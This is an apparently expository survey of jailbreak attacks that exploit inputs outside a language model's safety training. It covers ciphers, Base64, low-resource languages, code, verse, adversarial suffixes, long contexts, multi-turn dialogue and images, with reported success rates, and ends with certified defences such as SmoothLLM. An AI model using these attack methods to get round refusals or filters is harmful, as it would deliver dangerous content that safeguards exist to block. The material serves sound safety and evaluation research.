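# Out-of-distribution attacks on language models and the limits of in-distribution robustness guarantees

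## What a robustness guarantee for a language model claims

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from examples. Developers train most such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or a weapon, and some users look for wordings that get the answer anyway. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical statement about how well the refusals, or a filter placed around the model, prevent harmful output. Some guarantees are proofs that no small change to a given prompt leads to harmful output. Others are statistical bounds on how often harmful output follows when prompts are drawn at random from a fixed source.

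The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness broadly, as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when someone perturbs the input or when the input comes from a distribution unlike the training data. It lists resistance to attackers and performance on unfamiliar data as separate dimensions, but notes that such dimensions often overlap. Many attacks on language models involve both, because the attacker deliberately chooses a kind of prompt that was rare in the safety training.

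### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model" with a broad store of information. Post-training then makes the base model usable. It includes supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good answer, which practitioners call instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in the same order, with pretraining on large and diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training to make the model an assistant with stated values.

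Safety training mostly happens in post-training and uses the same methods. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the simplest approach, in which the developer combines a set of ordinary instructions and answers with a set of harmful prompts paired with refusals, then trains the model to make the target answers more probable. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over both sets, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to target answer y after prompt x. A mixture with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues that the paper cites.

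Developers often add a round of preference learning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model from Nvidia, describes using such pairs for safety. The safe answer to a harmful prompt is marked as better, and a needless refusal of a harmless prompt is marked as worse so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The developers built these pairs from the same underlying datasets as the safety fine-tuning, so both rounds started from much the same prompts.

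The training stages differ greatly in breadth. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data behind every stage. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study that fine-tuned the model's 7-billion-parameter version, gives the sizes. General pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages with some academic PDFs, while the instruction-tuning mixture held about 2.15 million samples. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per sample, the mixture would be about 1/2,700 the size of the pretraining text, and refusals normally make up only a fraction of such a mixture.

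Safety training sometimes begins before post-training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add safety material in a stage between pretraining and post-training, and they cite other groups that mix it into pretraining itself. On the base model Qwen3-8B, their method cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9% before any instruction tuning. They still describe safety training after pretraining as the usual practice.

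### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce output it was trained to refuse. In the usual formal account, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an attacker takes a request x that the model would refuse and submits a modified prompt x′, hoping to get an on-topic response to x. In one of the paper's examples, Claude v1.3 refused to say what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question was encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anthropic's July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 defines jailbreaks more broadly, as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, so a jailbreak in this sense may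 have to get past classifiers as well as the model's own refusals.

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. A judge that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A language model using a published scoring guide, based on how specific and convincing the answer is, gave it 4 out of 150, or 2.7%. The researchers also read the 50 final responses from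 one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which supports the lower figure. Larger models that know Zulu better might well have behaved differently.

False positives raise the reported attack success rate because each one counts a failed attack as a success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes. It compared six evaluators and found that their agreement with human labels differed greatly even when they ran on the same underlying model. Some studies therefore check apparent successes a second time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models, used a second, independent judgement for every apparent success.

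The number of attempts matters as much. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after ninety attempts. Nguyen's group sent Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the language-model judge classified none as harmful. With 100 responses per request, it classified at least one as harmful for half of the requests. However, some outputs were incoherent, and picking the worst of 100 responses magnifies the judge's mistakes.

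An attack success rate is thus an estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it estimates a probability over a whole population of attacks, of which the tested requests are a sample. To define that probability, a researcher has to state what counts as success, under what conditions the attacker works and which distribution the harmful requests come from. They think most published studies leave at least some of this vague.

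### Three distributions that "in-distribution" may refer to

A distribution, in this context, is a rule that assigns each possible prompt a probability of being drawn. A prompt is out-of-distribution if it has zero or very small probability under some named distribution. Without the name the term is close to empty, because at least three distributions are in play:

- The pretraining distribution is the broad body of text from which the model learns language and most of its abilities.
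- The safety-training distribution is the narrower set of prompts on which the model learns to refuse or answer safely.
- The certified distribution, written P, is the one from which a tester draws the prompts behind a statistical guarantee.

The tester chooses P, often long after training has ended. P may be a public benchmark or a log of customers' questions, and it need not resemble the data from either training stage.

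Any particular long prompt has a tiny probability under every one of these rules, because there are so many possible prompts. It is more useful to compare how much total probability each distribution gives to an attack kind, which is a family of prompts that are unusual in the same way, such as being encoded or translated.

The Base64 request shows how the three distributions can differ. Wei and colleagues suppose that large models learn Base64 during pretraining, since it is common on the web, and that safety training probably includes no such unnatural inputs. The prompt is then inside the pretraining distribution, in the loose sense that the model has learned to read such text, but outside the safety-training distribution. They call the resulting failure mismatched generalization, in which the model's ability to follow the instruction carries over to the new form but its habit of refusing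 does not. Whether the prompt is also outside P depends on how the tester builds the sample. P would exclude Base64 if the tester sampled only plain English requests and include it if the tester encoded a tenth of them, though the model's training would be the same in both cases.

Authors do not always say which distribution they mean. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) discusses harmful requests put into the past tense or translated into another language. Its abstract calls these "simple in-distribution exploits", while its introduction describes them as natural inputs that "lie just outside the distribution observed during training". Both descriptions are defensible. The paper writes q for the true distribution of natural language and D for the finite set of examples, drawn from q, on which a defence trains. Questions about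 how people used to make something are ordinary language, so q gives them a fair amount of probability, but D may contain hardly any. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) classifies the past-tense attack as mismatched generalization, which places it outside the safety-training distribution and agrees with Hu et al.'s introduction.

D could lack past-tense requests for two reasons. If D is a fair sample from q, as the notation has it, then the sample is too small, and more draws from q would eventually include them. *PAST2HARM* (2026) instead suggests that refusal data consist mostly of present-tense requests because people phrase direct requests that way. In that case the source itself is skewed, and a developer could collect ten times as much data from it without closing the gap. The second explanation seems more plausible for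 refusal data, because developers assemble them for a purpose and do not draw them at random from everything people write. In either case, a person told that a guarantee covers "in-distribution" prompts still needs to know whether past-tense requests had any appreciable probability under P, since a prompt can be natural English and have almost none.

### "For every" and "for most"

The two forms of guarantee apply to different sets of prompts. The failure set F is the set of all prompts on which the model or defence fails.

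A perturbation guarantee states that the model's output is safe for every prompt x′ within distance r of a given prompt x. In symbols, x′ is not in F for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r. The prompts within this distance form the perturbation set. If d counts altered characters, for example, the set contains all strings that differ from x in at most r characters. When inputs are lists of numbers, as images are, researchers usually measure the change with a fixed norm and call it a norm-bounded perturbation. This form of guarantee comes from work on classifiers. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states the original version, in which the classifier labels x correctly and no input within the permitted distance gets a different label. For language models, the requirement is safe output rather than an unchanged label.

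The guarantee must hold for every prompt in the perturbation set, which can be very large. Suppose a prompt has 100 characters and at most three of them may change, each to any of the other 94 printable characters on an English keyboard. The set then holds about 134 billion prompts, and the guarantee fails if even one is in F. Such guarantees are hard to prove, and training against the worst case tends to make models overly cautious, so some researchers aim for a weaker one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this aim as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". Its definition caps the share of failing prompts in the set at some small number κ. With κ at 0.1%, the set above could contain 134 million failing prompts and still satisfy the definition. That may be acceptable where typing errors cause the changes, but an attacker who can search the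 set needs to find only one failing prompt.

A claim about "most" changed inputs also depends on an unstated rule for how often each one comes up. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) makes this rule explicit by considering how probable a failure is when the input changes at random "according to a specified distribution". The same model could have a different probability of failure under a different distribution.

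A distributional guarantee is a "for most" statement about prompts of all kinds, rather than the neighbours of one prompt. It states with 95% confidence that P(F) is at most δ, where P(F) is the probability that a prompt drawn from P lands in the failure set F, and δ is a small number such as 0.01. The confidence level is needed because nobody can compute P(F) directly, so the tester has to bound it from a sample. The 95% describes this sampling procedure. If the tester repeated it many times, with a fresh sample and a newly computed bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be true. The rest would be false because their samples happened to contain unusually few failures.

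The mathematics behind such a bound usually assumes that prompts are sampled independently from one fixed distribution, P. This means that P does not change in response to what the model does, and that the outcome of one draw does not influence the next. A tester who writes 30 requests and paraphrases each a hundred times has 3,000 prompts but far fewer independent draws, since a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse many of the others. A human attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt breaks both conditions. Studies of attacks often adopt the assumption for convenience. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which examines defences that inspect the prompt, acknowledges that its significance tests treat prompts as independent.

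### An invented assistant

Suppose a company wants to measure how reliably its assistant refuses harmful requests. It has a very large pool of such requests, nearly all in plain English and the present tense, with almost none encoded or translated. The certified distribution P gives every request in the pool an equal chance of being picked. Testers draw 3,000 prompts independently from P and send each to the assistant once. Assume that the assistant always gives the same response to the same prompt, so that F is a definite set, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The assistant gives no harmful answer to any of the 3,000 prompts.

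## Identifying the kinds of out-of-distribution attack

The company's clean result is very little evidence of how the model handles requests in Base64 or Zulu, because the pool contained hardly any. This gap matters because experiments since 2023 have found that models that refuse a request in plain English often fail to refuse it in some other form. These failures fall into a few kinds of attack.

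In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) survey 129 papers on attacks and defences. They argue that the diverse, seemingly improvised attack strategies all stem from the basic abilities and training of language models, such as completing a passage, following instructions or carrying a skill from one language to another. Sorting attacks by the ability they exploit is more useful for judging a guarantee than listing individual jailbreaks, because a developer can train a model to refuse one prompt without changing the ability it exploits.

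### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Wei and colleagues attribute the Base64 example to mismatched generalization, in which a model's refusals generalise less far than its ability to read and answer requests. This can affect any ability that a model acquires in pretraining but that its safety training never exercises. Refusals still carry over to new forms to some extent. GPT-4 refused 66% of harmful requests in the most effective Base64 variant they tried, and more than 80% in the others.

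Their other explanation, competing objectives, is that the goals of training can conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt in ordinary English that sets the first two goals against the third, for instance by attaching harmless-looking demands about the wording of the reply. Once the model complies with those demands, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues checked that the demands themselves were responsible. When they replaced one demand with a neutral version, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the demands in another attack, its success rate fell from 25% to zero. The test used only 32 requests, so a 22% success rate means seven successes.

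The right remedy may depend on which explanation applies. A developer could in principle fix a mismatch by adding the missing kind of prompt to the safety training. Wei and colleagues expect competing objectives to persist even with more data and larger models, because the training itself rewards conflicting goals. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an elaborate role-play prompt may both bring those goals into conflict and differ from anything in the refusal data.

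*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps both categories and adds a third, a lack of adversarial robustness. This category applies to harmful requests that safety training covers, but with so few examples that a small change in wording can undo the refusal. The paper puts attacks that exploit more than one weakness in a fourth, mixed category.

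The evidence for mismatched generalization is mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the safety data for GPT-4 and Claude, so Wei and colleagues had to infer from the models' behaviour that Base64 was missing from it. They called for the experiment to be repeated on models with open training data.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers had used examples like these to guide safety training, so these requests should have been hard to get past the models. The researchers sent each request in 30 forms, including the unmodified request, and labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not score whether the answers were accurate or useful.

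GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unmodified requests and Claude answered none. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of these requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. On each model, every request succeeded with at least one of the 28 attacks. The researchers then tried the three most effective attacks on 317 more requests that both models had refused in their original wording. At least one of the three succeeded for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

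These well-known figures reflect competing objectives as well as mismatched generalization, because the strongest attacks combined an unusual form with demands on the wording of the reply. Without those demands, Base64 reached 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. The "at least one" figures also assume an attacker who can try every method on the list. All of these results are now historical, since the three models date from early 2023.

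The experiment's findings on role-play attacks have dated less than its rates. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including several that worked on GPT-4. The model even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. Other attacks still succeeded on all 32 requests, so training against one kind of attack had not protected the model against the rest.

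### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding or cipher replaces each letter with another symbol according to a fixed rule. Common ones such as Morse code appear in web pages and programming material, so they are in the pretraining distribution, but people who write refusal examples have little reason to use them.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of this gap in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, usually called the CipherChat study. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 harmful requests from 11 subject areas in several ciphers, along with instructions and three sample exchanges. For requests about crime, human reviewers first checked whether the replies were natural and relevant, a sign that the model could read and write the cipher. GPT-4, acting as judge, then counted the unsafe replies. The English results for crime are below, and a dash means the model produced too few sensible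 replies to score.

| Cipher | GPT-3.5: sensible replies | GPT-3.5: unsafe replies | GPT-4: sensible replies | GPT-4: unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar (shifted alphabet) | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII (numeric character codes) | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |

The weaker model looks safer in this table mainly because it understood fewer of the prompts. An attack's success rate is roughly c × u, where c is the share of prompts the model understands and u is the share of those that it answers harmfully. For ASCII, u is about 78% for GPT-3.5 (37.2 divided by 48) and 68% for GPT-4. These estimates are rough because the reviewers checked only 50 replies for each cipher, while the unsafe replies come from all 199 requests. Even so, the attack's higher success rate on GPT-4 seems to reflect better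 comprehension rather than weaker refusals.

For an attack to succeed through mismatched generalization, the model must be able to understand the prompt, but the prompt must be different enough from its safety training data that the model does not refuse. Yuan and colleagues tested the first condition by inventing ciphers that could not have appeared in pretraining, including a random reshuffling of the alphabet. The attack failed even with ten or more examples, because the models could not work out the cipher.

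Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none of the replies was unsafe, so being able to read an encoding does not by itself make a model vulnerable to it. People outside Anthropic can't tell from this result whether the safety training included such encodings or whether refusals learned in plain English carried over.

A model can use an encoding it never saw in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues cite work by Handa and colleagues in which models followed made-up ciphers that replace whole words, after reading the rule in the prompt. A more capable model might learn a shuffled alphabet in the same way, so the set of usable encodings grows with ability. In the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, 91% of GPT-3.5's replies to Base64 requests were unclear, while GPT-4 could read the requests. Claude v1.3 had the same trouble with ROT13, which shifts the alphabet, and Wei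 and colleagues expected later models to handle it. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter has to decode a message to flag it.

The CipherChat rates overstate what the encoding alone achieved, because the prompt also included sample exchanges with harmful answers. Without those exchanges, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies to ASCII requests fell from 68.3% to 6.5%, and with harmless exchanges in their place it was 2.0%. The rates for Morse and Caesar stayed higher, at 39.7% and 25.6% with harmless exchanges. When the harmful exchanges accompanied plain requests without a cipher, the rate was only 1.0%. It reached 70.9% when the requests were in plain English and only the surrounding instructions mentioned a cipher, so at least part of the effect must come from those instructions rather than from unusual text.

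### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Requests in such a language are rare in the safety-training distribution and close to the edge of the pretraining distribution, so both halves of the two-sided condition are uncertain. In one 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, 43.42% of the material was English, 0.047% was Tamil and 0.012% was Welsh, so the snapshot held roughly 3,600 times as much English as Welsh.

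Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, used these figures to choose Welsh and Tamil to compare with English on six models from 2024. Their study is more informative than most because it changes the form of a request but not its meaning, so a difference in the responses suggests that the form caused it. On average across the six models, harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time in English and 8.7% of the time in Welsh and Tamil.

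Results varied widely around the average. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 9% in English to 28% in Tamil, but the two Gemini 1.5 models gave no harmful answer in either Welsh or Tamil. Some attacks may have failed because the models properly understood only 44.82% of the written instructions in these languages. Broomfield and colleagues also used a generous criterion for success, counting any attack whose answer a judge scored above 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 in any of three runs.

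The choice of judge matters more for this kind of attack than for most, because a model that only partly understands a language tends to produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. Nguyen's two judges, for example, disagreed widely on the translation attack. High success rates for translated requests deserve little trust unless someone has read the responses. An evaluator also needs to check how well the model knows the language, since a newer model may understand far more than those of 2024 did.

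### Code and unusual tasks

Pretraining data includes large amounts of program code, but safety training consists mostly of questions and answers in ordinary language. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this gap to test whether models refuse less as prompts look less like ordinary language. They gave eight models 520 harmful requests written as code-completion tasks, in three versions that each looked less like normal sentences than the last. The attack's average success rate rose from 51% to 68% and then to 78%.

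The rise from 68% to 78% came from Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4, whose average went from 32% to 82%. The average for the other five models fell from 90% to 75%. Ren and colleagues attribute the fall in the smaller models to weaker code understanding, since these models often mistook the first word of the request for the whole task. This fits the two-sided condition, since greater distance from ordinary language helps the attacker only while the model can still understand the request.

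Ren and colleagues judged distance by eye, ordering the three versions by how much they resemble ordinary sentences. They did not measure how probable each version would be under any distribution. They also assumed that a prompt further from ordinary language is further from the safety-training data, which they could not inspect. Their result for programming languages fits this assumption. Claude 2 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests in Python, which is very common, and to 74% of the same requests in Go, which is less common.

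A prompt can also be unusual in the task it sets, even when its language is ordinary. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested 13 models on a benchmark built from 1,442 harmful requests. Some prompts gave the model the request directly, others asked it to choose between a harmful answer and a harmless one, and others asked it to judge whether a given answer was safe. Most models did worse at choosing and judging than at responding, although the subject matter was the same. Mou and colleagues suggest that this is because developers design the data and objectives of safety training around generating answers.

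Many of these failures are not jailbreaks, because a model that picks the wrong option has not given anyone dangerous instructions. They matter when a company uses a language model to screen another model's output. They also show that refusing a request and recognising a harmful answer are partly separate skills, so a guarantee for the first may not hold for the second.

### Changes of tense, style or verse

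Some attacks use only natural language. Poems and past-tense questions are familiar from pretraining but probably rare in safety training. Any competent model can read them, so the attacker easily meets the first half of the two-sided condition.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 62% for harmful requests in verse, across 25 models, and 71.3% for requests embedded in short stories, across 26 models, nearly all released in 2025. The text gives 71.3% as the overall result, but a table caption attributes it to the ten most effective prompts, and it is unclear which is correct. The stories also came with an analysis task that invited the model to restate the harmful content, so this attack looks more like a case of competing objectives than a change of style.

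These measurements are among the most recent for any kind of attack, and they suggest that stylistic changes still worked on leading models in late 2025. Testers can overlook a missing style more easily than missing garbled or encoded text, because a test set of thousands of varied English requests can look comprehensive even if none of them is in verse.

### Machine-optimised strings

Another kind of attack uses a search algorithm to alter a string of characters step by step, keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more probable. The attacker then attaches the finished string to a request. Peláez-González and colleagues distinguish methods that need access to the model's internals from methods that need only its outputs, or a substitute model for the attacker to practise on. Early strings were mostly unreadable. Later methods also select for readability, partly because simple filters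 can detect text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

An unreadable string has almost no probability under either the pretraining or the safety-training distribution, so it does not fit the two-sided condition, at least not as a whole. The model can interpret the request, which is usually still in plain English, and the string interferes with the refusal without having to mean anything. Peláez-González and colleagues therefore class these attacks under adversarial robustness rather than mismatched generalization. These attacks are also the closest kind to what a perturbation guarantee covers, because they can leave the request intact and add a string of limited length, whereas translating or encoding a request changes nearly every character.

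Success rates have varied greatly between models. Ren and colleagues reproduce earlier results for one well-known method, which needs access to a model's internals to build its strings. It had a success rate of 86% on GPT-3.5, 16% on the smallest Llama 2 model, 4% on Claude 2 and 0% on GPT-4. These figures are for models from 2023 and strings from one early algorithm. A tester could collect such strings and find that they all fail, but an attacker who runs a new search against the current model would not be drawing from that collection.

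### Very long contexts and conversations

As developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, attackers gained room for prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Each example may be ordinary text, but the prompt's length and repetition are unusual relative to safety training if that training consists mainly of short exchanges. Peláez-González and colleagues class this attack under competing objectives, because the examples encourage the model to continue a pattern that its safety training opposes. Mismatched generalization could plausibly contribute too, if the model has rarely been trained to refuse at the end of a very long text.

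The effect of a few examples in a prompt is less clear than the concern about many examples would suggest. Mou and colleagues found that a few examples can induce harmful responses, even though their examples for open-ended requests came from a general instruction dataset. In the CipherChat study, three harmful sample exchanges in plain English had little effect on GPT-4. A tester who certifies a model on short prompts should not assume that the result extends to prompts a thousand times longer, though neither study tested prompts of that length.

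Conversations add another kind of structure, since an attacker can spread a request over several turns. Broomfield and colleagues tested models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generations, comparing requests in a single prompt with the same content divided between turns. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations.

However, different requests succeeded in the two formats. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided between turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. But when requests asked for the answer in Welsh, a preview version of GPT-4 failed more often with single prompts (58% of the time) than with conversations (4%). A model's record on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in conversation, even when the two averages agree.

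The researchers in this study fixed the user's turns in advance. People who attack a model by hand can adapt each message to the model's last reply, so the 24.1% may well understate what they achieve.

### Images and mixed inputs

Many models now accept images. Peláez-González and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between models' abilities and their safety, because developers can gather pretraining images from the web but have to produce most safety examples by hand. A model may therefore be able to read a harmful request written in an image even though the request lies outside its safety-training distribution.

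Broomfield and colleagues tested this on the six models they had used for Welsh and Tamil. Putting part of a request into a single image gave an average success rate of 16.4%, and dividing it between several images gave 28.4%. In plain text, the success rate did not exceed 10% for any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests as text and 25% in one of the multi-image formats. Gemini 1.5 Flash was most vulnerable to single-image attacks, which succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 3% for text and 30% for several images of the same type.

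Images with text in Welsh or Tamil had an average success rate of 8.58%, against 22.35% for the English equivalents. The models understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions, which fits the two-sided condition. Oddly, the success rate exceeds the rate of understanding, perhaps because a success in any of three runs counted and the judge gave some credit to answers that missed the request. GPT-4o's 86% success rate on Welsh text in a single image also raises the average, which would be about 5% without it.

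The same study provides some of the best evidence that these attacks get past refusals because of their form rather than their subject matter. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt as a plain English instruction, then checked whether the model refused the rewritten version. This cut the success rate of the two most effective image attacks from 44% to 6%, while false alarms on harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. The model could evidently refuse most of these requests when they were in a familiar form, though part of the gain may come from giving it a second chance to refuse.

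Attacks that use unusual inputs can have a low success rate partly because the model refuses the format, even if it does not recognise the harm. One of the Claude Sonnet models refused 69.44% of harmless requests that came in unusual image formats. Such refusals may disappear if the developer later trains the model to be more helpful with images.

### Combined techniques

An attacker can use several of these kinds at once, as the strongest attacks of 2023 did. An attacker with ten simple techniques can choose one or more of them in 1,023 ways, before counting differences in order or wording. Safety training could include examples of all ten and still miss nearly all the combinations. For this reason, Wei and colleagues suspected that combinations would be the hardest attacks to defend against.

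*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) reported that one technique alone succeeded in one of seven harm categories on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, while a combination of techniques succeeded in five. The paper presents this as evidence for mismatched generalization, but the support is weak. The experiment covers a single model, and the paper reports results for only one of its three techniques used alone. That technique relies partly on an educational framing, which the paper lists as an example of competing objectives. Adding the third technique to the best pair made no difference.

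Ren and colleagues' code experiment is better evidence that novelty itself weakens refusals, since it changed one feature of the prompt in steps and tested eight models. Neither study determines whether the prompts became less similar to the safety training data or just more distracting. A study on an open model such as Olmo 3 could distinguish these explanations by counting how often each form occurs in the published safety data.

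### Attack kinds compared

The table lists the training distributions that each kind of attack falls outside. The hypothetical company's certified distribution P would assign little probability to any of these attacks. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are evidence that each kind of attack has worked, rather than estimates of how often it would work on current models.

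| Attack kind | Training distribution it leaves | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and ciphers | Safety training; common encodings remain within pretraining | Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3 (Wei and colleagues) | 2023 |
| Low-resource languages | Safety training, and partly pretraining | 8.7% in Welsh and Tamil against 4.3% in English, six models (Broomfield and colleagues) | 2025, on 2024 models |
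| Code | Safety training | Average rose from 51% to 78% with distance from ordinary language, eight models (Ren and colleagues) | 2024, mostly on 2023 models |
| Unusual tasks | Safety training | Most of 13 models did worse at choosing and judging than at responding (Mou and colleagues) | 2024 |
| Tense, style or verse | Safety training | 62% for verse, 25 models (Bisconti and colleagues) | 2026, mostly on 2025 models |
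| Machine-optimised strings | Safety training and pretraining, if unreadable | From 0% on GPT-4 to 86% on GPT-3.5 for one method (Ren and colleagues, from earlier work) | 2024, on 2023 models |
| Very long contexts | Safety training, in length and repetition | Classed as competing objectives in a survey (Peláez-González and colleagues) | 2025 |
| Multi-turn conversations | Safety training, in structure | 24.1% against 21.0% for single prompts (Broomfield and colleagues) | 2025, on models up to 2024 |
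| Images and mixed inputs | Safety training | 28.4% for several images and 16.4% for one, six models (Broomfield and colleagues) | 2025, on 2024 models |
| Combined techniques | Safety training, as combinations | Five of seven harm categories against one for a single technique, one model (Shida and colleagues) | 2026, on a 2025 model |

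## Checking a guarantee against small changes to the prompt

Researchers first developed perturbation guarantees for image classifiers. These guarantees assume that a small enough change to an input should not change how a system treats it. This is usually true of photographs, but a small change to a sentence often should change how the system treats it.

### From pixels to characters

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. To study such failures, they first limit how much an image may change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* limits the change to any single pixel, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255, or about 3% of the scale, for CIFAR-10, a collection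 of small colour photographs.

Suppose a classifier f is given an image x whose correct label is y. Let Δ be the set of permitted changes to x, and let L be a loss, which is larger when f does worse. The robust loss on x is the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in Δ. Adversarial training tries to reduce the average robust loss by searching for changes that raise the loss and training on them. The search can miss the worst change, so a certificate has to prove an upper bound on the robust loss without relying on it.

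One such method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version in 2019, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) rederives it as a special case of its own method. Suppose the classifier gives the right label on a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, that share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 99%, the most common label stays correct for every change smaller than 2.33σ. This holds for any classifier and any attack that stays within that distance.

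A letter cannot change by 3%, so guarantees for text count changes instead. Some count the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, in characters or tokens. Others keep the request fixed and limit the length of the suffix an attacker may add. Suppose a filter recognises a request as harmful. The defender can run it on the prompt with zero, one, two and so on up to L final tokens removed. One of these versions is the original request, so no suffix of up to L tokens can hide it. This takes L + 1 runs of the filter, each of which may raise a false alarm on a harmless prompt.

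### SmoothLLM's vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, adapted smoothing to jailbreaks after noticing that machine-optimised suffixes are brittle. One well-known method of building them, GCG, had success rates of 98% on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Altering a tenth of the suffix's characters at random could bring the rate below 1%. Their defence, SmoothLLM, works in three steps:

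1. It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each, without needing to know where a suffix might be.
2. It sends every copy to the model, and a judge classifies each response as harmful or safe.
3. It takes a vote and returns one of the responses from the winning side. A tie counts as safe.

If most of the responses are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful one. The judge also has to detect harm in any form the response takes, including a cipher or a language it handles poorly.

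The certificate gives the probability that the vote comes out safe. It depends on an assumption about the attack, which Robey and colleagues call k-unstable: the suffix works as long as fewer than k of its characters have changed, and fails as soon as k or more have. From k, the length of the prompt and the share q, one can calculate α, the probability that a single altered copy gets a safe response. The number of safe responses then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a safe vote is

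Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

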